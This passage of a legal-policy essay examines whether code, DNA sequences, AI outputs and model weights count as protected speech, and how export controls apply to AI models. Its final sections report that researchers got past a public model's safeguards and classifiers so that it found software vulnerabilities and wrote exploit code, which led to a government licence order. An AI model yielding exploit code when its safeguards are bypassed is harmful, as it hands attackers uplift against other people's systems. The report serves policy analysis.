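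Under this scheme, whether a file is executable matters only when it is published. BIS explains that a manufacturer needs a licence to email its firearm designs to a factory in Germany, whether or not the files are ready for a machine. If the manufacturer posts the same designs publicly, the EAR no longer controls them unless they are ready for insertion into a machine. It makes sense to apply the test there, because a print-ready file lets anyone with a printer make the item without the machinist that drawings would require.

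#### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns and gun parts, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company had already fought the federal government over the files, and that its legal battles continued after a settlement. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give certain digital files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm or a component. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law violated their freedom of speech.

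The Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) agreed with the earlier courts that code can be speech, but not that it always is. Under her opinion, a publisher must first show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. If the code is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, the First Amendment does not apply and the court does not need to weigh the state's reasons. To decide whether the First Amendment applies, judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates.

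Under *Junger*, courts in the Sixth Circuit go directly to whether the government has shown that the harm from publishing source code is real, whereas a publisher in the Third Circuit can lose before the court considers harm.

Like the judges in *Vartuli*, Krause considered how much the user has to think. She drew on earlier cases about aeronautical charts, one of which compared a chart to a compass because both are technical tools. She also rejected the idea that conduct becomes speech whenever someone could learn from it, giving the example of robbing a bank to teach bank robbery.

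Krause did not decide whether the gun files were purely functional. In its complaint, the company said that its "computer-aided manufacturing" files were ready for a printer and its "computer-aided design" files were not. But it did not say which type each listed file was, or what ideas any of them conveyed. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add these facts. They declined, so the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case.

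Commentators have read the decision differently. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, wrote on a gun-rights website that the court had held pure code unprotected, which goes further than the opinion does. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. Both are partly right, since much will depend on the evidence the next publisher brings.

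The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. Edwards points out that a single justice can prompt such an order, so it is weak evidence that the Court will take the case.

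### Letters that a supplier turns into a molecule

Biologists write DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each chemical unit. A researcher can send this string to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it back. The company's machines work from the letters alone, and nobody there has to know what the DNA does. By the test of executability, a sequence is therefore closer to a print-ready file than to a scientific paper, even though it contains no commands.

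Governments have mostly focused on screening orders rather than restricting the text. A 2024 US framework asked suppliers to compare orders with known sequences of concern, check that customers ordering those sequences had a legitimate use, and keep records. Its force came from federal funding, because researchers with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. Many suppliers also screen orders by choice.

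This approach works because the supplier is a separate company that can see the order and refuse it. The owner of a laptop or a home 3D printer needs no such supplier. Benchtop machines that make DNA also remove that check, which is why the 2024 framework covered their manufacturers too. Like any control list, screening can miss new dangers. But it doesn't require officials to decide whether a sequence is speech, mathematics or code, and scientists can keep publishing sequences.

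However, a supplier carries out only the first step. A tube of DNA is far from being a living organism, and the customer needs a laboratory and considerable skill to do anything with it.

### When a computer can act on a description

Two years after Fletcher predicted in *Bernstein* that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, the Second Circuit mentioned trial testimony about programs that could already turn an English description into source code. These programs were rudimentary, but the court expected that "instructions to other humans will increasingly be executable by computers as well". Like Fletcher, the court treated this as a reason to protect code.

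Coding agents have since made the prediction come true. In 2001, someone with a written description of how CSS worked had to be a programmer, or know one, to turn it into a working tool. Someone with a similar description of another system can now give it to an agent and may never read the code.

This undermines the contrast *Corley* depended on. Newman treated blueprints and recipes as protected because they do nothing until a person understands them. If an agent understands them instead, a description can produce its effect with hardly more human effort than DeCSS needed. The description then has a functional part under the reasoning in the opinion's main text, but is still clearly speech under the reasoning in the footnote about English. The court could easily hold both positions in 2001 because the translating programs barely worked.

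BIS's guidance on gun files has a similar problem. It covers any file that "a software program" can convert with minimal help, and in 2021 BIS presumably had ordinary file converters in mind. If an agent is also a software program, the guidance could cover a drawing or a written specification once an agent can reliably convert it. A document that has been on a public website for years might then come under control because a company released a better model. Defense Distributed made a related complaint about New Jersey's law, arguing that "what 'may be used' by one programmer can be totally useless to another". Krause answered that the law covers only certain digital models that can in fact program a printer, whatever the skill of the person holding them. On her reading, coverage doesn't depend on the programmer's skill, but it still depends on what the software can do.

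Agents also supply what a text leaves out. Suppose a user types one sentence asking for a program that solves repeating-key ciphers, and the agent writes one that works. The sentence is now executable, even though all the useful knowledge came from the model. So the fact that a machine can carry out a text no longer shows that the text provided the help.

To test whether the disputed text helps the agent, someone could give the agent the bare request ten times, and then ten more times with the text attached. If the agent succeeds nine times in each set, the text added nothing. If it succeeds once without the text and nine times with it, the text supplied something the agent lacked. That could be a single equation, which no machine could run as a program.

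### The work that remains

Many designs describe physical objects, which software cannot build by itself. Suppose a project needs 40 hours of programming and 400 hours in a workshop, and an agent reduces the programming to one hour. The total falls from 440 hours to 401, a saving of about 9%. If the project is only programming, the total falls from 40 hours to one, a saving of almost 98%.

Testing widens the gap between software and physical designs. An agent can run a program hundreds of times overnight and use each failure to correct it. Someone has to make, fit and try a physical part, and if it fails, the fault may lie in the material or a badly adjusted machine as easily as in the design. Biological work can be slower still, and researchers have begun laboratory trials to find out how far novices get with AI help. So a machine-readable design may still be far from usable, and a rule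 that treated every such design like DeCSS would restrict much harmless engineering.

This reply works for guns and molecules, but not for software that attacks other software, which needs no workshop. Averages can also hide the most important case, a group with a good workshop but no programmers. Those 40 hours may have been its only obstacle, and the agent removes it. Customers can also buy some of the physical work, since machine shops make parts from a file just as DNA suppliers make molecules from a string of letters. But this brings in another person, who can ask what the part is for.

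## Whether a model's output is protected speech

In the encryption cases, Bernstein wanted other cryptographers to read and criticise his own idea, a cipher called Snuffle. Now suppose a student asks a model how to build a cipher from a hash function, and the model produces 64 lines of working code. The student didn't have the idea, and nobody at the company that trained the model has seen the answer. Even if the text matched Snuffle character for character, it isn't clear that anyone has spoken. If nobody has, the government may be able to restrict the answer far more easily than it could restrict Bernstein.

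### Whose speech an answer could be

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) considers each possible speaker and rejects them all. The paper argues that the developers are not speaking, because they built a system that can produce almost any text. Training set its weights, and the developers can't predict what it will write. The AI system has no constitutional rights, and neither do most people outside the United States. A corporation's speech rights come from the people who make it up, so the company has no claim if none of them is speaking.

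Salib argues that a user who asks a model for an answer is a listener until she adopts the answer as her own, for instance by posting it. In his example, Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's haiku mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. If anyone has made a mistake, it is Betty. GPT-4 wrote the haiku at Salib's request, and he thinks that makes no difference.

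The step about developers is the easiest to attack. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher because the company chooses the training sources and uses human feedback to adjust the results. They admit that this argument may be too broad, since a company's hiring decisions also influence what it publishes. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, is more confident and relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' curation of posts as editorial judgment.

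The editorial argument works well for a rule about a model's political opinions, because the developer may have deliberately shaped them. But a company can hardly have exercised editorial judgment over a new theorem that nobody there knew existed, so the argument works badly for a rule about that kind of output.

Other writers look for evidence of a human connection to the output. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts ask, among other things, how much of the training data people created and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. He thinks the output of current chatbots still has that human connection. But the answer could vary between uses of the same model. A user who rewrites a prompt twenty times shapes the result much more than one who types "prove this conjecture" and leaves the model to work overnight.

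### What readers and users can claim

Volokh and colleagues think the best argument for protecting a model's output is that people have a right to receive information, and they can learn from a text whoever or whatever wrote it. The government could not ban Aristotle's books, for example, even though he has no constitutional rights.

Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks those rights are much weaker when the speaker has none. The disagreement is largely about two Supreme Court cases.

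In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. Volokh and colleagues point out that the Court relied on the recipients' rights, and that the sender was a foreign government. Salib reads the case as mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government had a legitimate reason to refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the result depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib replies that in *Bridges v. Wixon*, another immigration case, the Court protected a union organiser because he was already in the country and so had speech rights of his own. He adds that the Court also deferred to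 the government in a case about journalists who wanted to interview prisoners, which did not involve immigration.

*Lamont* looks closer to the chatbot case, since it concerned text reaching a reader rather than a person crossing a border. Relying on *Kleindienst* may also commit Salib to more than he wants. The law in that case excluded people for their political views, and the Court let it stand. Yet in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. That position would be harder to explain if readers' rights were as weak as *Kleindienst* suggests.

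Users also need material for their own speech. Several appeals courts have protected people who film the police in public, because they can later show the film to others. Volokh and colleagues regard AI programs as tools of the same kind and think the First Amendment fully protects them. Salib agrees that models can be tools for speech, but he would apply intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test that the Second Circuit used for the DVD program.

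These labels could decide a case about, for example, a law that forbids models to produce mathematical results that would substantially help someone break encryption in current use. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means, so a court might ask why the developer couldn't warn the affected companies first instead. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law would probably survive if it did not block much more mathematics than necessary. Under *Kleindienst*, a genuine security reason might be enough.

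### Algorithms and weights

A developer writes the training and inference algorithms that create a model and run it. Training produces the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Commentators disagree about which of these the First Amendment protects.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares a short program for making a toy model with a list of the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert can't read the list. He concludes that people use source code to exchange ideas, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. He allows that a restriction on weights might violate the rights of users if it stopped them from using a model at all, or the rights of someone who released weights as a political protest. The government could still restrict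 the protester's release if its reason was important and unrelated to the message.

Rozenshtein considered the first exception minor because most people used models through a company's servers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity, so the exception matters more now.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also expect courts to protect the algorithms but not the weights. They liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. This overstates the precedent, because Judge Fletcher left the question of object code open.

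Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reverses the ranking, giving a language model's weights a stronger claim to protection than algorithms. He argues that algorithms are instructions, which courts have given governments considerable freedom to restrict, while weights are data representing a huge collection of human speech that people selected and arranged. He thinks weights can encode a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He doesn't accept that weights lose protection because nobody can read them, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either.

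The CD comparison is weaker than it looks because a CD player reproduces the song a musician recorded, while a model usually produces text that is not in its training data. Paradis acknowledges this difference but says existing doctrine gives no reason why it should matter. His argument also depends on the training data being speech. He sets aside models trained on protein structures or board game moves, and it is unclear how he would treat a model whose mathematical skill came mostly from practice on problems whose solutions a computer checked.

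| | Algorithms | Weights | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher | Likely protection | Likely no protection | Likely protection, as an amplified form of the user's speech |
| Paradis | Weaker protection, as instructions | Strict scrutiny for language models | Largely an open question |
| Rozenshtein | Protection for source code that people can read | No general protection | Users may have a right to run models |
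| Salib | Not his subject | Not human expression | Weaker protection, as something people read or as a tool |
| Volokh and colleagues | Not their subject | Not their subject | Likely protection, mainly through users' rights |

### What courts have decided

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 she let most of the claims continue. She accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were.

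Conway's order is narrower than a ruling that AI output is not speech. It left the company free to make a better argument later, and a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts.

She also allowed product-liability claims, as long as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes two competing legal approaches, treating AI as a product and treating it as a speaker. The product approach suits complaints about missing age checks, but it would help much less with a dangerous equation, because the danger comes from the information the equation contains.

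In July 2026 a judge refused to end the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Courts can punish defamation even though it is speech, so the ruling need not mean that AI output lacks protection. But the case raises the question of whose state of mind counts, because a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving this "sensational". The theory apparently relies on the chatbot's own statements about Google, which are shaky evidence because a chatbot that makes false statements about Starbuck can also make them about Google.

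Other suits raise the speech question more directly. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the website Techdirt, condemn such apps but consider the law far too broad.

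### Instructions for a crime

American law already has rules for people who help criminals by giving them information. The best-known case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 1997. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought it murdered three people in Maryland in 1993, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

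For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book, but argued that the First Amendment still protected it from liability. The court disagreed and let the suit go ahead, distinguishing the book's detailed instructions from abstract advocacy of crime. It also warned that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability if a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. That limit could protect the publisher of a chemistry textbook, for example.

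Congress adopted a similar limit in 1999. 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) makes it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using one. The law applies only if the person sharing the information intends it to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

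Section 842(p) covers information that pertains "in whole or in part" to the manufacture or use of the weapons it names, and the information need not be specific, secret or sufficient. An equation from a library book could therefore qualify if someone sent it to a bomber in order to help, though presenting the same equation in a lecture would be lawful. In this respect the statute handles abstract formal content better than *Edler* or the EAR, because someone who knowingly supplies the information a bomber lacks can't use its generality as a defence. But the statute is limited to the named weapons, so it would not cover a theorem that helped a thief break encryption.

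Both rules work poorly when a model supplies the information. Courts have no accepted way to find that a model intended or knew something, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge instead. Suppose a company has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning violence. The company may be almost certain that its model will talk to one of the ten, but the chance that any given user is among them is only one in a million, so the company does not know that this user intends a crime. The case against the company becomes stronger if the user describes a plan, a classifier flags the conversation, and an employee reads it and does nothing.

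Paradis thinks existing doctrine would support laws against AI systems that generate instructions for murder-for-hire or for making illegal drugs. He is probably right about the subject matter, but the older cases involved human authors and publishers whose intentions a court could examine.

Lawmakers could drop the requirement of intent and make developers take reasonable care instead. The warning in *Rice* about mere foreseeability would threaten such a law if a model's answers have full protection as speech, but not if Salib is right.

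### Publishing, answering and releasing

A government worried about a dangerous theorem could restrict the mathematician who wants to publish it, the answer a model gives to one user, or the weights of the model that found it. The constitutional risk is very different in each case.

#### A person who publishes an AI-found theorem

The government's legal risk is greatest when a person adopts a model's output and publishes it, because even on Salib's view that person is speaking. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI research as a prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The same standard would presumably apply to a mathematician's paper. A theorem is usually several steps away from a working attack, so the harm will seldom look immediate. A very abstract result is therefore especially hard to suppress,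 even if an expert attacker is missing only that result.

It shouldn't matter that the mathematician did not find the proof herself, but some theories make this less certain. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, whose position Lawfare summarises, argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty", which Columbia Journalism Review explains as the requirement that a speaker know what he is saying when he says it. Presumably nobody has read all 17.4 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge knows what the theorem states and has chosen to tell people that the file proves it. A newspaper that posts a large archive of leaked documents is in much the same position, and it would be strange if the newspaper lost protection for every page its editors had not read.

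#### A model that answers one user

The law is most uncertain on whether a model's output is protected speech. A company that chooses to block an answer normally raises no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains only the government, but a law that orders the company to block it may raise one. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* argues that laws regulating a chatbot's message face strict scrutiny unless the output falls into an unprotected category such as incitement or true threats. Salib thinks such laws need only a legitimate reason or, if the model counts as a tool, must pass intermediate scrutiny.

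The incitement exception doesn't help the government much, because an accurate answer to a technical question doesn't urge anyone to do anything. The exception covers only speech that is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it, which Salib considers very difficult to show for AI output.

Salib's distinction between generating a text and publishing it might let the government stop a model from giving a mathematician a proof, even though it could not easily stop her from publishing it. The cases about filming the police offer a good argument against such a restriction. Courts protect recording, even though the person recording hasn't said anything yet, because later speech depends on it. It is unclear how far this argument extends to models, since a camera captures events that its user can already see.

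#### A developer that releases weights

The government is most likely to avoid strict scrutiny when it restricts weights, because few people use them to convey ideas and it can justify a rule by what a model enables people to do. Paradis is the main dissenter among these writers. But restricting weights also affects far more lawful activity than blocking one answer, since a model that could find an attack on a cipher may also help thousands of students with algebra.

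A licensing system would probably have to test models by reading their outputs. Mark and Scher think a court might therefore call some of its rules content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Salib responds by citing *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres*, in which the Supreme Court upheld special zoning for adult cinemas. Officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply the rule, but the rule was meant to prevent crime in the neighbourhood. Mark and Scher think the government could win even under strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

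Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher list clear standards for approval and the protections familiar from *Freedman*: a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government. These safeguards would burden the government little if courts later decided that weights are not speech, and could keep courts from striking the system down if they decided that weights are speech.

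Placing the burden of proof on officials is the riskiest of the safeguards. Evaluators may need months to find out what a new model can do, and a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If officials must approve every model they cannot yet prove dangerous, some dangerous models will get through. Congress could allow a short fixed period for testing, but a court would still have to decide how short that period must be.

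As of 13 October 2026, the Trump administration had not publicly released its framework for AI models, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered. Clear standards should be easier to provide, since officials only have to write and publish them.

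## Export rules applied to model outputs and model access

First Amendment protection for a model's answers matters only if some law restricts them. Export-control law may already restrict them, because the ITAR's "technical data" and the EAR's "technology" are kinds of information, regardless of who or what produces it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further by requiring a licence for access to two entire models, without naming any kind of answer.

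### Ordinary questions, controlled answers

The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested whether publicly available models could produce technical data. Just Security reports that the group worked with an expert whose former work for the State Department was to analyse whether the ITAR covered particular items. The testers asked models from four leading American developers directly about several categories of equipment on the Munitions List, without trying to get round safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

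The Institute presents this as a proof of concept. Nobody built the items, so some of the answers may have been wrong. The testers sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a roadmap, but this means outsiders can't repeat the work. "At least one category" could mean anything from a single success to success in nearly every category. The expert also judged the answers' legal status rather than their uplift, and even a mundane detail about an obsolete gun can be technical data. The tests had no baseline for what a foreign engineer could have found without the model.

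#### Who the exporter is

If a user in China gets technical data from an American model, someone has presumably exported that data. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. The Institute concludes that, for a closed-weight model, this is the company that built the model and gave the user access. The user is the recipient, so the user can't be the exporter. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user used deceptive prompts to get the data.

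This is probably right for a developer that runs its own chatbot. It is less clear when another company builds a product on the model, since that company chooses the customers while the developer sets most of the safeguards. If an American asks the question and emails the answer to Shanghai, she is presumably the exporter of the email. The Institute leaves aside open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers, so no answer has to cross a border.

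#### Private answers from public sources

Models learn largely from public text, so much of what they produce is already outside both sets of regulations. The Institute gives several reasons why training on public text doesn't exempt every output. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, so providing it doesn't count as publication, even if anyone can open an account. Some training text counts as published under the EAR but didn't reach the public through a channel the ITAR recognise. A model can also combine or extend its sources and produce controlled information that none of them contains.

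The argument about new information is strong when the model reasons beyond its sources. An engineer who worked out an unpublished radar component and emailed the design abroad could need a licence, and it is hard to see why a model's design should be treated differently. The argument is weaker when the model only selects from published material. In the earlier example of 40 published suggestions, a model that names the right three adds only the fact that those three belong together. An official could plausibly call that fact required for the device, since it may save a beginner thirteen years. By that reasoning, an engineer who emailed a colleague abroad a reading list with the useful papers marked might also need a licence.

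A developer that posted every answer on a public website would face less risk under the EAR than one that kept its users' conversations private, just like the engineer who posts her filter design online.

#### Classifying answers as they appear

To comply fully, a company would have to classify each answer before the user saw it. An expert may need hours to classify one document. The company would also need to know the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate, and whether anyone had already published the same information.

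An automatic filter for export-controlled information would mostly flag harmless answers, because controlled answers are presumably rare. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, contain controlled information. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 95 controlled answers and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged answers would be controlled.

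The alternatives are to block whole fields of engineering, which would ruin the model for students and manufacturers, or to run it anyway and risk violations. The Institute wants officials to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that no filter catches everything, and consider what foreign models can already do. It is more optimistic about managing foreign employees' use of unreleased models inside a lab, where companies can adapt the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use to screen staff and log access.

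### Tailored help with public facts

Using a chatbot is often more like consulting an expert than looking something up. A user may describe a fault, try the suggested repair and come back if it fails. The Institute is referring to this kind of use when it warns of an "on-demand technical consultant" for foreign adversaries. Export-control law has separate rules for consultants, and some apply even when the consultant uses only public information.

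Section 120.32 of the ITAR defines a "defense service" to include assistance or training that helps a foreign person design, make, repair or use a defense article. Section 124.1 requires State Department approval for such assistance even when the helper relies entirely on public-domain information. Suppose a foreign team wants the motorised turntable that points a military telescope to settle faster. An American engineer who spends a week helping them may need approval, even if everything she tells them comes from a textbook that she could mail them without approval.

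A narrower rule, section 744.6 of the EAR, bars Americans and American companies from giving unlicensed "support" to certain foreign projects, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence in listed countries. Support includes any service that the provider knows may assist such a project. A provider can break the rule without transferring an item subject to the EAR, for example by giving advice based on published facts. Under British law, the need for a licence can also depend on end use. Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control* explains that exporters may need a licence for an AI system if they know or suspect that its outputs could support programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

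These rules probably fit chatbots and abstract formal content better than the law of publication does, because they cover help given to a particular recipient for a particular purpose, which is close to what uplift measures. Answering a foreign missile team's question with a textbook equation can count as assistance, however general the equation is.

The rules on assistance cover only someone who gives help, which makes them hard to apply to a company with millions of users. Unlike the engineer, the company usually doesn't know whom it is advising, and it is unclear whether it "knows" what a user typed if nobody has read the conversation in its logs. The ITAR rule also doesn't cover a dangerous project that involves no defense article. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* tells defense companies to consider the definition of defense services when they work with algorithms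 and model weights. Neither department appears to have applied the rules on assistance to a public chatbot.

### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Control List, under a new entry, 4E091. The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to check than what the model can do, but it is a weak indicator of any particular danger.

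The entry excluded weights that a developer had already published because, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can practically contain them after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once weights are published, but thinks export controls can still work at other chokepoints.

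The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule, including entry 4E091, only on 19 November 2026, though many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as the end of the rule. The regulations therefore still contained an entry for model weights when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but officials relied on other provisions.

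### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to the government. An official told Axios that the administration then unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

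On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreign national. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the restricted activities as sending the models abroad, transferring them within or between foreign countries, and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

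Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

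The EAR provision is meant to keep items from the intelligence services of certain countries, so it is a poor match for an order that also shut out a Canadian accountant and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

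Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute, which opposed the order, pointed out that users can hide a foreign location with ordinary software, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers abroad. If the models had stayed on for Americans, someone determined to get a particular answer could therefore have found an American to ask for it. The total shutdown closed that route, but it also took the models away from everyone the order was meant to protect.

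Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process for emerging technologies and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, a baseline comparison that the judges in the encryption cases never requested.

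#### How the restrictions ended

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter didn't mention Fable 5. Semafor had also reported that officials worried about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry matches the provision Lutnick had cited much more closely than a general ban on foreigners does. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place.

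Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The arrangement resembled a conditional licence, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

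### A cyber weapon or a routine demonstration

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the White House's AI policy, gave the government's side on X. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, and that they had issued the order "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Sacks argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. He found it hard to understand how the company could describe a bypass "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" as less than serious (New Kerala, 2026).

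Anthropic first replied that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight models, and all of them could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a licence requirement for Fable 5 could hardly have kept that demonstration from China.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. One focused on whether the outputs obtained through the bypass were available elsewhere, and the other on what else the bypass could unlock. Officials had reason to ask the second question because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a complete failure of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. Tests of weaker models on the original examples don't answer that question.

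Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It said the technique got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin. Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. That makes its account more credible, though its own product was at stake. Lutnick had given no contrary evidence in his letter, and Miller noted when the controls were lifted that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials.

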